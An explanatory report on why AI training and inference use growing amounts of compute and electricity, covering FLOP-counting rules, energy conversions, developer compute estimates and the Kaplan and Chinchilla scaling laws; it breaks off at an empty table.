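# Why AI training and inference use ever more compute and energy

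## What training and inference are, and how they use electricity

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and so do the agents that now write much of the world's software. Building a model and using it both require a vast amount of arithmetic, which specialised chips use electricity to perform. This arithmetic is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, each a single addition or multiplication, and the total amount is called compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research group that collects data on the AI industry, shows that the compute used to train the leading ("frontier") language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Electricity use has also risen fast, but more slowly than compute, because newer chips do more arithmetic with the same energy.

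### How developers make a model

A language model is a long, fixed sequence of calculations containing many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The number of parameters, written N, ranges from under a billion in small models to a trillion or more in large ones. The model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025) estimates that a token is three quarters of an English word on average, so a 400-word answer is a little over 500 tokens. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. Software then picks one of the likely ones, adds it to the text and runs the whole calculation again. An answer of 500 tokens therefore takes about 500 passes through the model.

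The parameters start out as random numbers, so the model's predictions start out random too. In pretraining, the first and usually the longest stage of training, the developer runs the model over a huge body of text and has it predict each next token. A forward pass produces the prediction. A backward pass then calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error, and the training software adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The number of tokens in training, D, counts a token again each time the model processes it. For example, the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the EU's AI Act describe a model that went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, so its D is about 10 trillion.

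After pretraining, a model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. All later training is called post-training. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software adjusts it to reinforce whatever led to high scores. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. When attempts are scored automatically, such as by comparison with a known answer or by a software test, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR is central to making reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer.

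A reasoning model and an ordinary instruction-following model can share most of their training. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) accounts for the energy that went into Olmo 3, an open family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. At each size, one base model branched into an instruction-following version and a reasoning version, which differ only in the last stages of post-training. Developing the models also involved a larger set of experiments, failed runs and comparisons beyond the final runs. Most published training figures leave out the compute used for this work, known as development compute.

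Inference means running the finished model to produce output. Test-time compute is the compute a model uses to answer one question, and reasoning models use a lot of it.

### Two counting rules

When a model processes a token, it uses each parameter roughly once, multiplying an incoming number by the parameter and adding the result to a running total. That is two operations per parameter, so a forward pass through a model with N parameters takes about 2N FLOP per token, whether the token is in the prompt or the answer.

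Training adds the backward pass, which costs about twice as much as the forward one. Each layer of the model has to work out two things, how the error depends on its parameters and how it depends on the numbers it received from the layer before, and each takes about as much arithmetic as the original calculation. Two plus four makes 6N FLOP per training token, and over D tokens:

C ≈ 6ND

Both counts come from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a 2020 OpenAI study by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues. The European Commission now offers companies the formula as one of two ways to estimate training compute for regulatory purposes, and asks for estimates accurate to within 30%. In one of its examples, training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion, or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

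The rules are approximations, and they leave out the compute needed to relate each token to the ones before it. This step, called attention, takes more compute as the text gets longer. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that it adds a fraction n/12d to the compute for a forward pass, where n is the number of tokens in view and d is the model's width, meaning how many numbers it uses to represent each token. With a width of 8,000, attention adds about 1% for a text of 1,000 tokens and roughly doubles the compute for a text of 100,000.

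Researchers also differ on which parameters to count in N. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, essentially the table that turns tokens into numbers, while DeepMind's later Chinchilla study counted all parameters. The difference matters for small models, but in large ones the table is a minor part of the total.

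Both rules need a far bigger correction for mixture-of-experts models. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many alternative blocks, called experts. N then means the active parameters, the ones a given token passes through. Epoch AI cites the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters and activates 37 billion for each token. By the 2N rule, each token takes about 74 billion FLOP. Using the full parameter count would give a figure about 18 times as high. Most frontier developers have moved to this design, so the total parameter count is now a poor guide to how much compute a model needs to run.

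### Paying once and paying at every use

Training requires compute once, however many people later use the model, while inference requires it at every use. If training takes 6ND FLOP and each token afterwards takes 2N, inference has used as much compute as training once the model has processed 3D tokens, or three times as many as it was trained on.

The Commission's example model, which was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, would reach that point after generating about 10 trillion. Epoch AI put ChatGPT's traffic in early 2025 at a billion messages a day. With that much traffic and 500 tokens per answer, the model would generate 10 trillion tokens in 20 days.

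The rules also show that training on more data increases only the compute used for training, while adding active parameters increases the compute used for both training and every later answer. A reasoning model can multiply the compute used per answer even if N stays the same, because it generates many more tokens.

### From FLOP to electricity

A watt is a unit of power, the rate at which a device uses energy. A watt-hour is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour. A kilowatt-hour (kWh) is a thousand watt-hours, and a gigawatt-hour (GWh) is a billion. Converting FLOP to gigawatt-hours requires knowing the speed of the chips, their power draw, and the power used by everything around them.

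Nvidia's H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022, is the usual reference. NVIDIA lists its speed at 1,979 trillion FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. That figure assumes a shortcut, sparsity, which lets the chip skip some multiplications by zero and which ordinary training runs do not use. Epoch AI therefore halves it, to 989 trillion, or roughly 10^15 FLOP per second. (Anyone comparing chips should check for this, since manufacturers are not consistent about which figure they print.)

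Chips never reach their peak speed in a training run because they spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or results from other chips. The share of peak speed they achieve is their utilisation. Epoch AI puts it at 30–50% in training and uses about 10% as a rough figure for inference, where memory limits the chips' speed more. Dividing a run's FLOP by the speed each chip achieves gives the chip-seconds it needs, and dividing those by 3,600 gives chip-hours. The Commission's second method of estimating compute reverses this calculation: number of chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation.

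Chip-hours times the power of a chip gives the energy used by the chips alone. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. The servers that hold the chips also have ordinary processors, memory and fans that use electricity, as do the network switches that link the servers. Cooling and losses in power conversion add to the total. The standard measure of cooling and conversion losses is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the power entering the whole site divided by the power reaching the computing equipment. A PUE of 1.0 would mean no cooling and no losses. Mytton's *How much energy do data centers use?* gives an industry average of 1.5 and a figure of 1.08 for Google's American sites, both from 2023.

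PUE does not cover the power that servers and networks use beyond the AI chips, because they count as computing equipment, so that power needs a separate multiplier. Based on a breakdown of Nvidia's GB200 systems, Epoch AI estimates that a server draws 1.53 times the power of its AI chips and that other equipment, mainly networking, adds 14%, which makes the multiplier 1.74. With a PUE of 1.4 at peak load, the total is 2.44, so the AI chips account for only about 40% of the site's power. Morrison and colleagues combine the same 1.74 with a PUE of 1.2, the actual figure for the Texas datacentre where they trained their models, and get about 2.1. They note that earlier work, including their own, multiplied chip power by PUE alone. From here on, datacentre energy means the full total.

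A site with a low PUE can still waste electricity, because idle chips draw power and PUE counts that power as useful. interface's *From Chips to Grids* criticizes European monitoring rules for tracking PUE and total consumption but not how heavily the chips are used.

### A worked example

Recent frontier models take around 10^26 FLOP to train, according to Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*. On H100s at 40% utilisation, with a total overhead of 2.1, the sum goes like this:

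- 10^26 FLOP ÷ (10^15 FLOP per second × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.
- 69 million chip-hours × 0.7 kilowatts = 49 GWh at the chips.
- 49 GWh × 2.1 = 102 GWh of datacentre energy.

A cluster of 100,000 H100s would need 29 days for this and would draw about 150 megawatts throughout.

The 102 GWh estimate is probably a little high, because it assumes 1.47 kWh of datacentre energy per chip-hour and chips rarely draw their full rated power. For the larger Olmo 3 base model, Morrison and colleagues, who measured the power draw of their H100s, report 1.12 million chip-hours and 1.51 GWh, or 1.35 kWh per chip-hour. For a much bigger run, xAI's Grok 4, Epoch AI estimates 246 million H100-hours and 310 GWh, or 1.26 kWh per chip-hour. Epoch AI inferred the hours from xAI's rather vague public statements. Its calculation uses a higher overhead than 2.1 but assumes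 that chips average three quarters of their rated power. Either ratio would lower the estimate to around 90 GWh.

Utilisation and the choice of chip make more difference than that. The table shows the datacentre energy needed for the same 10^26 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic.

| Chip | Peak speed (FLOP per second) | Power per chip, with overhead | At 30% utilisation | At 40% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
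| H100 | 1.0 × 10^15 | 1.5 kW | 136 GWh | 102 GWh | 82 GWh |
| GB200 | 2.5 × 10^15 | 2.5 kW | 93 GWh | 70 GWh | 56 GWh |
| Rubin | 4.0 × 10^15 | 2.5 kW | 58 GWh | 43 GWh | 35 GWh |

The speed and power figures for the GB200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, come from the research firm SemiAnalysis. The row keeps the overhead at 2.1 for comparison; Epoch AI's 2.44 would raise the middle figure from 70 to 81 GWh. The row for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, uses Nvidia's specification for a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 chips, so it is a manufacturer's claim rather than a measurement. The same specification lists a speed more than four times higher in 8-bit arithmetic, which uses less precise numbers. A developer who could train that way at 40% utilisation would need only about 10 GWh, but that utilisation would be hard to sustain because faster chips are harder to keep supplied with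 data.

By January 2026, the H100's share of Nvidia's AI revenue had fallen below a tenth, according to The Decoder's (2026) report on Epoch AI's sales data. Analysts still use the chip as a unit of measurement, stating a datacentre's capacity in H100-equivalents whatever chips it contains.

The same conversion gives the energy used for a single answer. Epoch AI assumed that GPT-4o, OpenAI's main chat model in early 2025, had 100 billion active parameters and wrote 500 tokens, which takes 10^14 FLOP. One H100 running at 10% utilisation does that in about a second. The chip and its share of the rest of the datacentre draw roughly 1,050 watts during that second, so the answer uses about 0.3 watt-hours.

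### What these amounts look like

A 10-watt light bulb uses 0.3 watt-hours in a little under two minutes. The average American household uses about 29,000 watt-hours a day, or 10,500 kWh a year. The 102 GWh in the worked example would supply nearly 10,000 households for a year. Ten average wind turbines generate about that much in a year, based on Epoch AI's figure of 10 GWh per turbine. A datacentre drawing a gigawatt, roughly the demand of a million American homes, would use 102 GWh in a little over four days.

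Ostrovsky compares the 310 GWh used to train Grok 4 to the energy a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. That comparison counts each person's share of all the energy used in the American economy, including petrol, heating and industry. But the same 310 GWh would cover a year's household electricity for about 30,000 homes.

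## How fast compute has grown and what it is spent on

Epoch AI's figure of fivefold growth a year is for the largest training runs, which use only part of a developer's chips. Developers also use their chips to run experiments, most of which never become products, and to answer users' questions. Compute for all these uses combined has grown about fourfold a year at OpenAI and probably faster at Anthropic.

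### The fivefold trend

Epoch AI's fivefold figure is based on language models that ranked among the five largest by training compute when they were released. Training compute in this group has doubled every 5.2 months and grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. Our World in Data, which charts Epoch AI's database, reports slightly slower growth for all notable AI models, whatever their field, at about 4.3 times a year since 2010.

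When a developer publishes the compute for a model, the database uses that number. Otherwise Epoch AI's researchers estimate it, for example from which chips the developer used and for how long. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, the count covers pretraining and fine-tuning and isn't adjusted for precision, so an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one, although chips perform 8-bit operations faster.

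Few leading developers still publish how much compute they use, so most figures are indirect estimates, which can be wrong by a factor of 30 or more (Bachler, *AI leaders say they want transparency*, 2026). That is about two years of growth at fivefold a year. Epoch AI's dashboard gives no error range for the growth trend. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a rate of 4–5× a year and notes that data on closed models is limited after early 2025.

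Errors in single estimates have little effect on a trend this steep if some are too high and others too low, but they matter more if the recent estimates are all too high. If today's largest runs used a third of the compute Epoch AI estimates, growth since 2020 would be about 3,300-fold (4.1× a year) instead of 10,000-fold. If they used a tenth, growth would be 3.3× a year. The long-run trend is therefore fairly reliable, but growth over the last year or two could be very different from what the chart shows.

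### More chips, better chips and longer runs

Developers have increased the compute used in training runs by using more chips, using faster chips and running them for longer. These three factors multiply together, and run length is the most clearly measured. Epoch AI took 38 of the largest language models released after 2020 with estimated training times, and fitted a line to the logarithm of training time against release date. It found that training time has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.3 to 1.5. The interval comes from bootstrapping, which repeats the fit on many random resamples of the same models to measure how much the result varies.

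That leaves growth of about 3.6× a year for the chips. Nvidia's Blackwell generation came roughly two years after the H100, and a GB200 is about 2.5 times as fast, which works out at 1.6× a year. If the chips in training clusters have improved at that pace, the number of chips in a run has had to grow about 2.2× a year:

1.4 (longer runs) × 1.6 (faster chips) × 2.2 (more chips) ≈ 5

The last two numbers are rough because developers keep chips for several years. The average chip in use therefore improves less smoothly than the newest one on sale, and developers have to make up any shortfall by adding more chips. On these figures, longer training runs account for about a fifth of the growth since 2020, measured on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI puts their contribution at about a third since 2018 and expects runs to stop lengthening at around nine months.

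The cost of training has risen more slowly than compute, by 3.5× a year according to Epoch AI, which implies that a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much training compute each year. This is close to separate estimates of the improvement in chip performance per dollar, which are 1.35× a year in Epoch AI's analysis of run length and 1.49× a year since 2023 on its dashboard. Cheaper computation therefore accounts for a modest part of the growth in training compute, and the rest comes from developers spending far more.

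### Anthropic's disclosure

In December 2026 Anthropic gave outsiders a rare chance to check such estimates. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer and the lead author of the 2020 study behind the 6ND rule, published a curve of the company's pretraining loss, a measure of how well its models predict text. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) was a reply to OpenAI, which had published its own curve a month earlier. The curve came with a statement that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

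Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who also co-wrote the 2020 study, said the same day that some of the models under 10^26 FLOPs advanced the frontier of capability, and that some used far less compute than that. He also said that people outside the company generally overestimate the compute behind Claude. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, reported his remarks in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, cites a clarification by McCandlish that the limit covers post-training as well as pretraining.

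As in the worked example, 10^26 FLOP takes about 100 GWh on H100s. Anthropic also trains on Amazon's Trainium2 chips, but these are about as energy-efficient as chips of the H100's generation, so 100 GWh is a reasonable upper limit on the energy used to train most of its 2026 models.

The disclosure weakens the fivefold trend less than it might seem to, because Epoch AI counts a model as frontier if it is among the five largest by compute when it comes out, however capable it is. Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that the highest estimate in the database was about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and that the top seven models all came from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. Anthropic could therefore have trained every Claude model with little compute without lowering the highest estimates.

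It is harder to tell whether the estimates for other companies are also too high. About half of the notable models in the database have no compute figure, and many of those are the newest leading models. If outsiders overestimated Claude's compute, they may have overestimated GPT's too. But Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors. If so, an estimate that assumes ordinary efficiency would be too high for Claude and about right for the others. Outsiders cannot settle this until more companies publish their numbers. The best evidence for a much larger run is still Grok 4, from 2025. Epoch AI's estimate of its chip-hours comes to between 2.6 and 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP at 30–50% utilisation.

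"Most" also leaves room for exceptions, which are likely to be the biggest models. A developer releases small and medium-sized models alongside its largest, so most of its models can fall under a limit that the largest exceeds. Vladimir Nesov, a commentator who estimates the size of closed models, makes this point in the discussion that backslashN started. He thinks that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, used more than 10^26. He guesses 3 × 10^26 for the first Fable 5 model and expects about 1.5 × 10^27 for the larger model that Anthropic plans to start pretraining in January 2027. He infers these figures from prices, loss curves and hardware, so they could easily be wrong. He had earlier put the Opus 4 models at 3 × 10^26, at least three times what he now thinks several of them used, an example of the overestimates McCandlish complained about.

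Anthropic benefits from looking efficient, so its account of itself deserves some caution. But it also disclosed information that AI companies normally keep secret, and it invited more regulation in its statement. IT之家 reports that Anthropic wants to lower the threshold at which rules apply to large developers from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, and that McCandlish expects the change to affect his own company more than most others. He accepts that compute is still essential to AI research.

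The trend toward larger training runs is better supported than the claim, often made alongside it, that the most capable models must be the ones with the largest runs. Some of the models that advanced the frontier in 2026 used less compute than Grok 4 had the year before. McCandlish credits better algorithms for much of the recent gain, though algorithmic improvements have not reduced total compute use.

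### Training runs, development and inference

Developers use compute for the final training runs that produce their released models, the development work behind those models, and inference for users. Companies usually report the first two together as research and development (R&D), which makes training appear to use more compute than it does.

Denain and Wu (2026), of Epoch AI, estimated that final training runs accounted for 10–23% of R&D compute spending at three companies, with the rest going to development. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to research and experiments, and that other AI companies show the same pattern.

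Inference also takes a large share of compute. OpenAI used roughly equal amounts for R&D and inference in 2025, after using more for R&D the year before. According to press reports used by Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for R&D in 2025 and had $4.5 billion in revenue with a gross margin of 40%. That margin implies that serving customers cost the other 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion, so R&D made up about 60% of the combined spending.

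If R&D takes 50–60% of a developer's compute and final training runs take 10–23% of that, then final runs take between 5% and 14% of the total. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from different companies and uses spending as a proxy for compute. Even so, a published estimate of a model's training compute probably leaves out most of the compute its developer used that year.

The figures are also consistent with Anthropic's disclosure. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic paid about $1.95 for an hour of H100-equivalent compute in 2024. At that price, a 10^26 FLOP run at 40% utilisation costs about $135 million, or 3% of Anthropic's $4.1 billion R&D spending. If final runs took 10–23% of that spending, that share would have covered three to seven runs of this size.

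Anthropic now publishes a snapshot of how it allocates its compute in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The paper also includes measures of how much AI research is done by AI and how well people oversee the company's agents. Anthropic expects the numbers to change if developers agree to slow down together. It plans to let outside evaluators monitor them from within the company, which would make them much easier to trust than estimates from leaked accounts.

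### Growth at each company

In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of the total compute that five leading developers use, including for research, training and inference. The table shows their capacity at the end of 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
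| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The intervals for DeepMind and Meta are wide because both labs are part of companies that also use AI chips for other purposes, such as choosing advertisements. Google also rents chips to other firms. DeepMind may well have had more compute than OpenAI.

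OpenAI's figure is the most reliable because OpenAI is the only one of the five to have disclosed its power capacity over several years. That capacity roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Because the chips also improved, computing capacity grew faster, from about 103,000 H100-equivalents to 386,000 and then to 1.7 million. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains the conversion from power to H100-equivalents, which assumes that each year's new capacity contained the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling at about that time.

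The same document checks the result against OpenAI's spending on cloud computing, reportedly $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. The two methods nearly agree for the end of 2025, with 1.64 million H100-equivalents from spending and 1.74 million from power. They differ more for the end of 2024, when the spending method gives 506,000. Growth during 2025 was therefore 3.2-fold by the spending method and 4.5-fold by the power method. Epoch AI prefers the power figures, which need fewer assumptions.

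Anthropic's compute seems to have grown even faster, from about 209,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.19 million a year later, nearly sixfold. The evidence is weaker, though, because the 2025 estimate relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity. Anthropic's reported spending on compute rose only 2.7-fold, from $2.5 billion to $6.8 billion. Epoch AI suggests that much of the new capacity may have arrived late in 2025, so Anthropic paid for only a few months of it that year. Its Amazon and Google chips may also be cheaper than Nvidia's.

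Both companies' compute grew faster than the world's total stock of AI compute, which roughly tripled in 2025. Epoch AI thinks the five developers together still used less than half of that stock. The rest ran other companies' language models, recommendation systems for social media, image and video generators, and much else. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, and Anthropic's spending reportedly doubled from $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second.

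### Why single runs can lag behind

A developer's total compute can grow several-fold in a year without its training runs growing much. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute in one year and 400 in the next. In the first year, it gives 60 units to R&D and uses 9 of them for the final training runs of three models, or 3 units each. In the second year, inference takes a larger share, so R&D gets half of the total, or 200 units. The company uses 20 of these for the final runs of five models, or 4 units each. Each model gets only a third more compute than the year before, although the company's total has quadrupled.

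AI companies have good reasons to move in this direction. Customers pay for inference, and demand has grown quickly. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Larger models also cost more to run per answer, so a developer with many users has a reason to keep its models small even when it could afford to train bigger ones. Experiments need the same chips, and if they lead to a better training method, the next model may need less compute to reach a given level of performance.

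Anthropic evidently had enough chips for far larger training runs than most of its models received. At 40% utilisation, its whole capacity at the end of 2025 could have completed a run of 10^26 FLOP in about two and a half days. Developers do not train that way, because their chips are in different places and most are in use for other work. But even the Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic, with about 470,000 H100-equivalents, could have done it in six days. Spread over three months, the run would need about 32,000 H100-equivalents, less than 3% of Anthropic's total.

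The gap is smaller at OpenAI, whose compute grew about fourfold a year up to 2025, close to the growth rate of the largest training runs. If the estimate for GPT-6 Astra is right, training it took the equivalent of 16 days of the company's entire capacity at the end of 2025. Training runs can grow more slowly than total compute, but they could not have grown much faster for long, because they would eventually have needed every chip the company had.

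Electricity use rises with total compute. Running OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at full load for a year would use about 16,600 GWh, excluding cooling. Training GPT-6 Astra would have used around 660 GWh, or about 4% of that, assuming GB200 chips at 40% utilisation.

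## Scaling laws: why better models have needed more compute

Developers were willing to pay for ever larger training runs because the results were predictable. A model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as its parameters and training text increase. Researchers can fit that curve to small models and use it to predict a larger model's error before paying to train it. The fitted formulas, called scaling laws, also show that each further improvement takes far more compute than the last.

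### How researchers measure the error

The error in these formulas is the pretraining loss. To calculate it, researchers run the model over text, take the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, and average the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). The loss is 0 if the model gives every correct token a probability of 1, 0.69 if it gives each a probability of one half, and 2.3 if it gives each a probability of one tenth. Some authors call this loss "log-perplexity" or "cross-entropy".

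No model can reach zero loss, because text is partly unpredictable. Many words could follow "I went to the", so even a perfect predictor would have to spread its probability among them.

### The power laws of 2020

In the study behind the 6ND rule, Kaplan and colleagues trained models with as few as 768 parameters and as many as 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They measured how the loss changed with model size, data and compute, each time making sure that the other factors were not holding the model back. All three relationships were power laws, which means that multiplying the quantity by a given factor always lowers the loss by the same percentage. For model size, for example, the fit was

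L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

| Quantity | Exponent | Fall in loss from doubling it | Fall in loss from ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 5% | 16% |
| Training tokens | 0.095 | 6% | 20% |
| Compute, used in the best way | 0.050 | 3% | 11% |

The shape of the model hardly mattered. A 40-fold difference in the ratio of width to depth changed the loss by only a few percent.

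Since the exponent for data is larger than the one for parameters, it may seem odd that the study led developers to build huge models and train them on relatively little text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, points out the apparent contradiction. The explanation is that those two exponents describe models that have trained until they stop improving, and a developer with a fixed budget can stop much earlier. Kaplan and colleagues fitted another formula to the loss during training, where S is the number of times the training software has updated the parameters and N_c and S_c are constants:

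L = (N_c / N)^0.077 + (S_c / S)^0.76

The exponent on S is ten times the exponent on N, so the error due to too little training shrinks quickly, and most of what remains is due to the model's size. Larger models also learned more from each token. Training therefore used the least compute to reach a given loss when the model was very large and training stopped with the loss still about 10% above its eventual limit. Compared with training a smaller model to within 2% of its own limit, this took 2.7 times as many parameters but 65% less compute, because it needed 7.7 times fewer updates.

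Under the resulting rule, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of data as C^0.27, so a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times larger but use only 1.9 times as much text. Developers roughly followed this rule. OpenAI trained the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, and DeepMind used the same number for the 280-billion-parameter Gopher. The 530-billion-parameter MT-NLG was trained on 270 billion tokens, about half a token per parameter.

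Kaplan and colleagues had no theory to explain their exponents, and they knew that the laws could not hold indefinitely. At a large enough scale, their formula for compute predicts a lower loss than their formula for data allows. The two formulas cross at around 10^24 FLOP, with a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, though these estimates could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. Gopher, trained with 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, was already close to that point.

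### Chinchilla

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) repeated the exercise at DeepMind, training more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, they estimated the best split of compute between parameters and data in three ways.

The first method was to train each size of model for four different lengths of time and find which run had the lowest loss for each amount of compute. The second was to fix nine compute budgets, between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and train models of many sizes on each. At every budget, loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because smaller models lacked capacity and larger ones were trained on too little text. The third was to fit a formula to all the final losses at once. With compute written as C, the best model size grew as C^0.50, C^0.49 and C^0.46 respectively,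 far from Kaplan's exponent of 0.73. Parameters and data should therefore grow at about the same rate, which at the compute levels of the time meant about 20 tokens per parameter.

By this estimate, Gopher was about four times too large. Hoffmann and colleagues tested the claim by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. On BIG-bench, another large collection of tasks, it scored 65.1%, compared with 54.4% for Gopher. Chinchilla also uses a quarter as much compute per generated token.

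Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that a single pair of large models is limited evidence. Chinchilla also had a better optimiser, the software that adjusts the parameters, and its larger training set may have contained more of the test material. But it scored higher than the other model on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and lower on only four, and these differences don't easily explain so wide a margin.

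### Finding the best split

The formula from the third method is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. A/N^α is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for training on a limited number of tokens. The two penalties together are the reducible part of the loss.

With a budget of C = 6ND, a developer who makes the model 1% larger has to use 1% fewer tokens. The size penalty then falls by α percent and the data penalty rises by β percent. Enlarging the model is worthwhile as long as the fall is bigger than the rise, so the best split is where they are equal:

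α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

Substituting D = C/6N and solving for N gives the best size, and dividing C/6 by that size gives the best number of tokens:

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half, and a developer with 100 times as much compute would train a model ten times larger on ten times as much text. If β is smaller than α, extra data reduces its penalty more slowly, so the developer needs to put more of each increase in compute into data.

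### The corrected fit

Hoffmann and colleagues made mistakes in fitting this formula. It gave a best size of 40 billion parameters for Gopher's budget, although their other two methods pointed to nearly 70 billion. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from the published charts and found that the reported formula did not fit it. The error ranges were also impossibly narrow. Ranges that tight would have taken more than 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. The fitting software had stopped too early, and the paper had rounded the results so heavily that the rounding alone distorted the predictions. The corrected fit is

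L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

For Gopher's budget, this formula gives a best size of 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, which is almost exactly what DeepMind had built. The correction therefore removed the inconsistency and left the main conclusion standing. The formula also shows what was wrong with Gopher:

| Model | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
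| Gopher (280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens) | 0.050 | 0.131 | 2.001 |
| Chinchilla (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens) | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.976 |

Gopher did worse mostly because it was trained on too little text. By the same formula, a well-proportioned model could have matched Gopher with about half the compute. The difference in predicted loss is a little over 1%, but small changes in loss can go with large changes in test scores.

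Other formulas may fit better than Chinchilla's, which assumes that the penalties for limited model size and limited data simply add up. *Skaling* (2026) combines the effects of size and data in a way closer to Kaplan's. On one large set of training runs, its error in predicting the performance of bigger models was about a third of the Chinchilla formula's.

### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run, and the small adjustments at the end reduce the loss. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule, designed for about 130 billion tokens, for all their models. Losses measured partway through that schedule were too high, which made short training runs look less effective than they could be.

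Later work found that other things mattered more. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) reconstructs Kaplan's experiments and makes a series of corrections to them. It starts from an exponent of about 0.88 for model size, which Kaplan and colleagues had found before they adjusted for batch size, the number of tokens the model processes between updates.

- Counting the compute in the model's last layer lowered the exponent to 0.70. That layer is a large share of a small model and a minor part of a big one, so leaving it out had made the best size seem to grow too fast.
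- Correcting the warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises, brought it to 0.60. Kaplan's warm-up lasted 1.6 billion tokens, which is too long for models that need only a few billion in total.
- Tuning the optimiser for each size of model brought it to 0.52.

The last result is close to Hoffmann's 0.50 even though the learning rate did not decline at all in those runs, so the schedule was not essential. Another 2024 study, on reconciling the two laws, also traced most of the gap to Kaplan's way of counting parameters and to the small size of the models. Researchers now accept that increasing parameters and data roughly equally gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. Most developers have more to consider, since they also pay to run the model afterwards and may run short of good text.

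### What it takes to halve the error

Nothing can reduce E, so progress has to come from the two penalties. Halving the size penalty takes 2^(1/0.348), or 7.3, times as many parameters. Halving the data penalty takes 2^(1/0.366), or 6.6, times as many tokens. Compute is proportional to the product of the two, so halving the reducible part of the loss takes about 49 times as much compute. (With the exponents that Hoffmann and colleagues originally reported, it would have been about 90 times.)

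The table starts from Chinchilla and halves the reducible loss three times. The energy column uses the assumptions of the earlier worked example.

| Reducible loss | Total loss | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Datacentre energy on H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
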